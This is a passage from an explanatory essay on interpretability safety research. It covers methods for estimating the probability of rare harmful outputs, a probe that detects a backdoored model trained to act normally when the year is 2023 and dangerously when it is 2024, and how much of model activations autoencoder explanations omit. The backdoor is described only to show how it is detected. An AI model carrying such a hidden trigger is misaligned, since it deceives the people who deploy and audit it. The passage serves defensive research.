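Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better to estimate what the unexplained parts typically do. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the related problem of estimating the chance of an output too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction, using three small transformers and eight kinds of random text. The true probabilities, which they measured with about four billion samples, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method they tested could run the model only about 65,000 times.

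*Importance sampling* draws inputs that are more likely to produce the output, then corrects for the change in sampling. If $p(x)$ is an input's normal probability and $q(x)$ is its probability under the new method, each input that produces the output counts as $p(x)/q(x)$. For example, suppose a model gives a certain output exactly when the prompt contains a word that occurs once in a million prompts. We could include the word in half our prompts and count each one that produces the output as two millionths. On average, half the prompts produce it, so the estimate averages one in a million.

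Searching for inputs works only if the search finds one that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton's other approach, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need such an input. Their best version records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part of every activation with the second part of every other, which turns 65,000 real activations into over four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the output.

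Importance sampling was more accurate overall than extrapolation, and both were better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because some triggers may be impossible to find with any feasible search. Researchers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output without first finding an example of it.

Extrapolation assumes that the two parts vary independently, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), this assumption mostly led to overestimates. Parulekar and Liu developed a method that approaches the rare output in stages, for example by splitting a one-in-a-million chance into six successive one-in-ten chances. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates similarly, this method was more accurate than extrapolation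 in two of the three models and about as accurate in the third. Extrapolation did better when they penalised underestimates much more, as someone trying to prevent a catastrophe might want to.

Neither study explains what inside the model causes the output. They also cover only single tokens and very artificial text, so they are far from estimating the chance that a deployed model will carry out a harmful plan. But a reader can understand a probability at a glance, and the calculation can use whole activations, including weak signals that an explanation would leave out.

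### Is a measured omission good enough?

One objection to covering every weak part is that a complete explanation would be as complex as the network. In the task with four numbers, the only proof that lost nothing had to check every input. A larger network has far more to describe, and the part that looks like noise may have no short description. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious research, which aims for complete understanding, from pragmatic research, which aims to be useful for particular safety tasks.

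Some safety tasks don't need an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a backdoored model that behaved normally when the year was 2023 and dangerously when it was 2024. The probe was built using only pairs of statements unrelated to the backdoor, such as a model answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. It detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The probe uses the whole activation, so it has no reconstruction error, but it doesn't show how the backdoor works. The activations for normal and triggered behaviour were also far apart, which would make this an easier case than a faint signal.

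When people do need an explanation, researchers can keep it short and report what it omits. For example, Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method in which one model writes a text description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to the website AI Beat (2026), the descriptions preserve 60–80% of the variance in Claude Haiku and Opus models, which leaves 20–40% unexplained.

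That is a useful warning beside a fluent paragraph, but it doesn't mean that 60–80% of the paragraph is true. A description that mostly repeats the prompt might allow much of the activation to be rebuilt while revealing little about what the model does with it. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which this shortcut was common among models that describe activations.

Auditors should also report how much of the network their tools examined. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs among Anthropic's experimental tools for investigating behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, describes an autoencoder for the later Claude Mythos Preview that was trained on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Even a perfect score on that layer would leave the calculations in other layers unexplained.

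Researchers also need to agree on how to calculate FVU. StefanHex points out in a forum post that people use different methods. Suppose two tokens each have a squared error of 1, but their squared distances from the average activation are 2 and 100. Dividing the total error by the total distance gives an FVU of about 2%. Calculating FVU for each token and then averaging gives about 26%.
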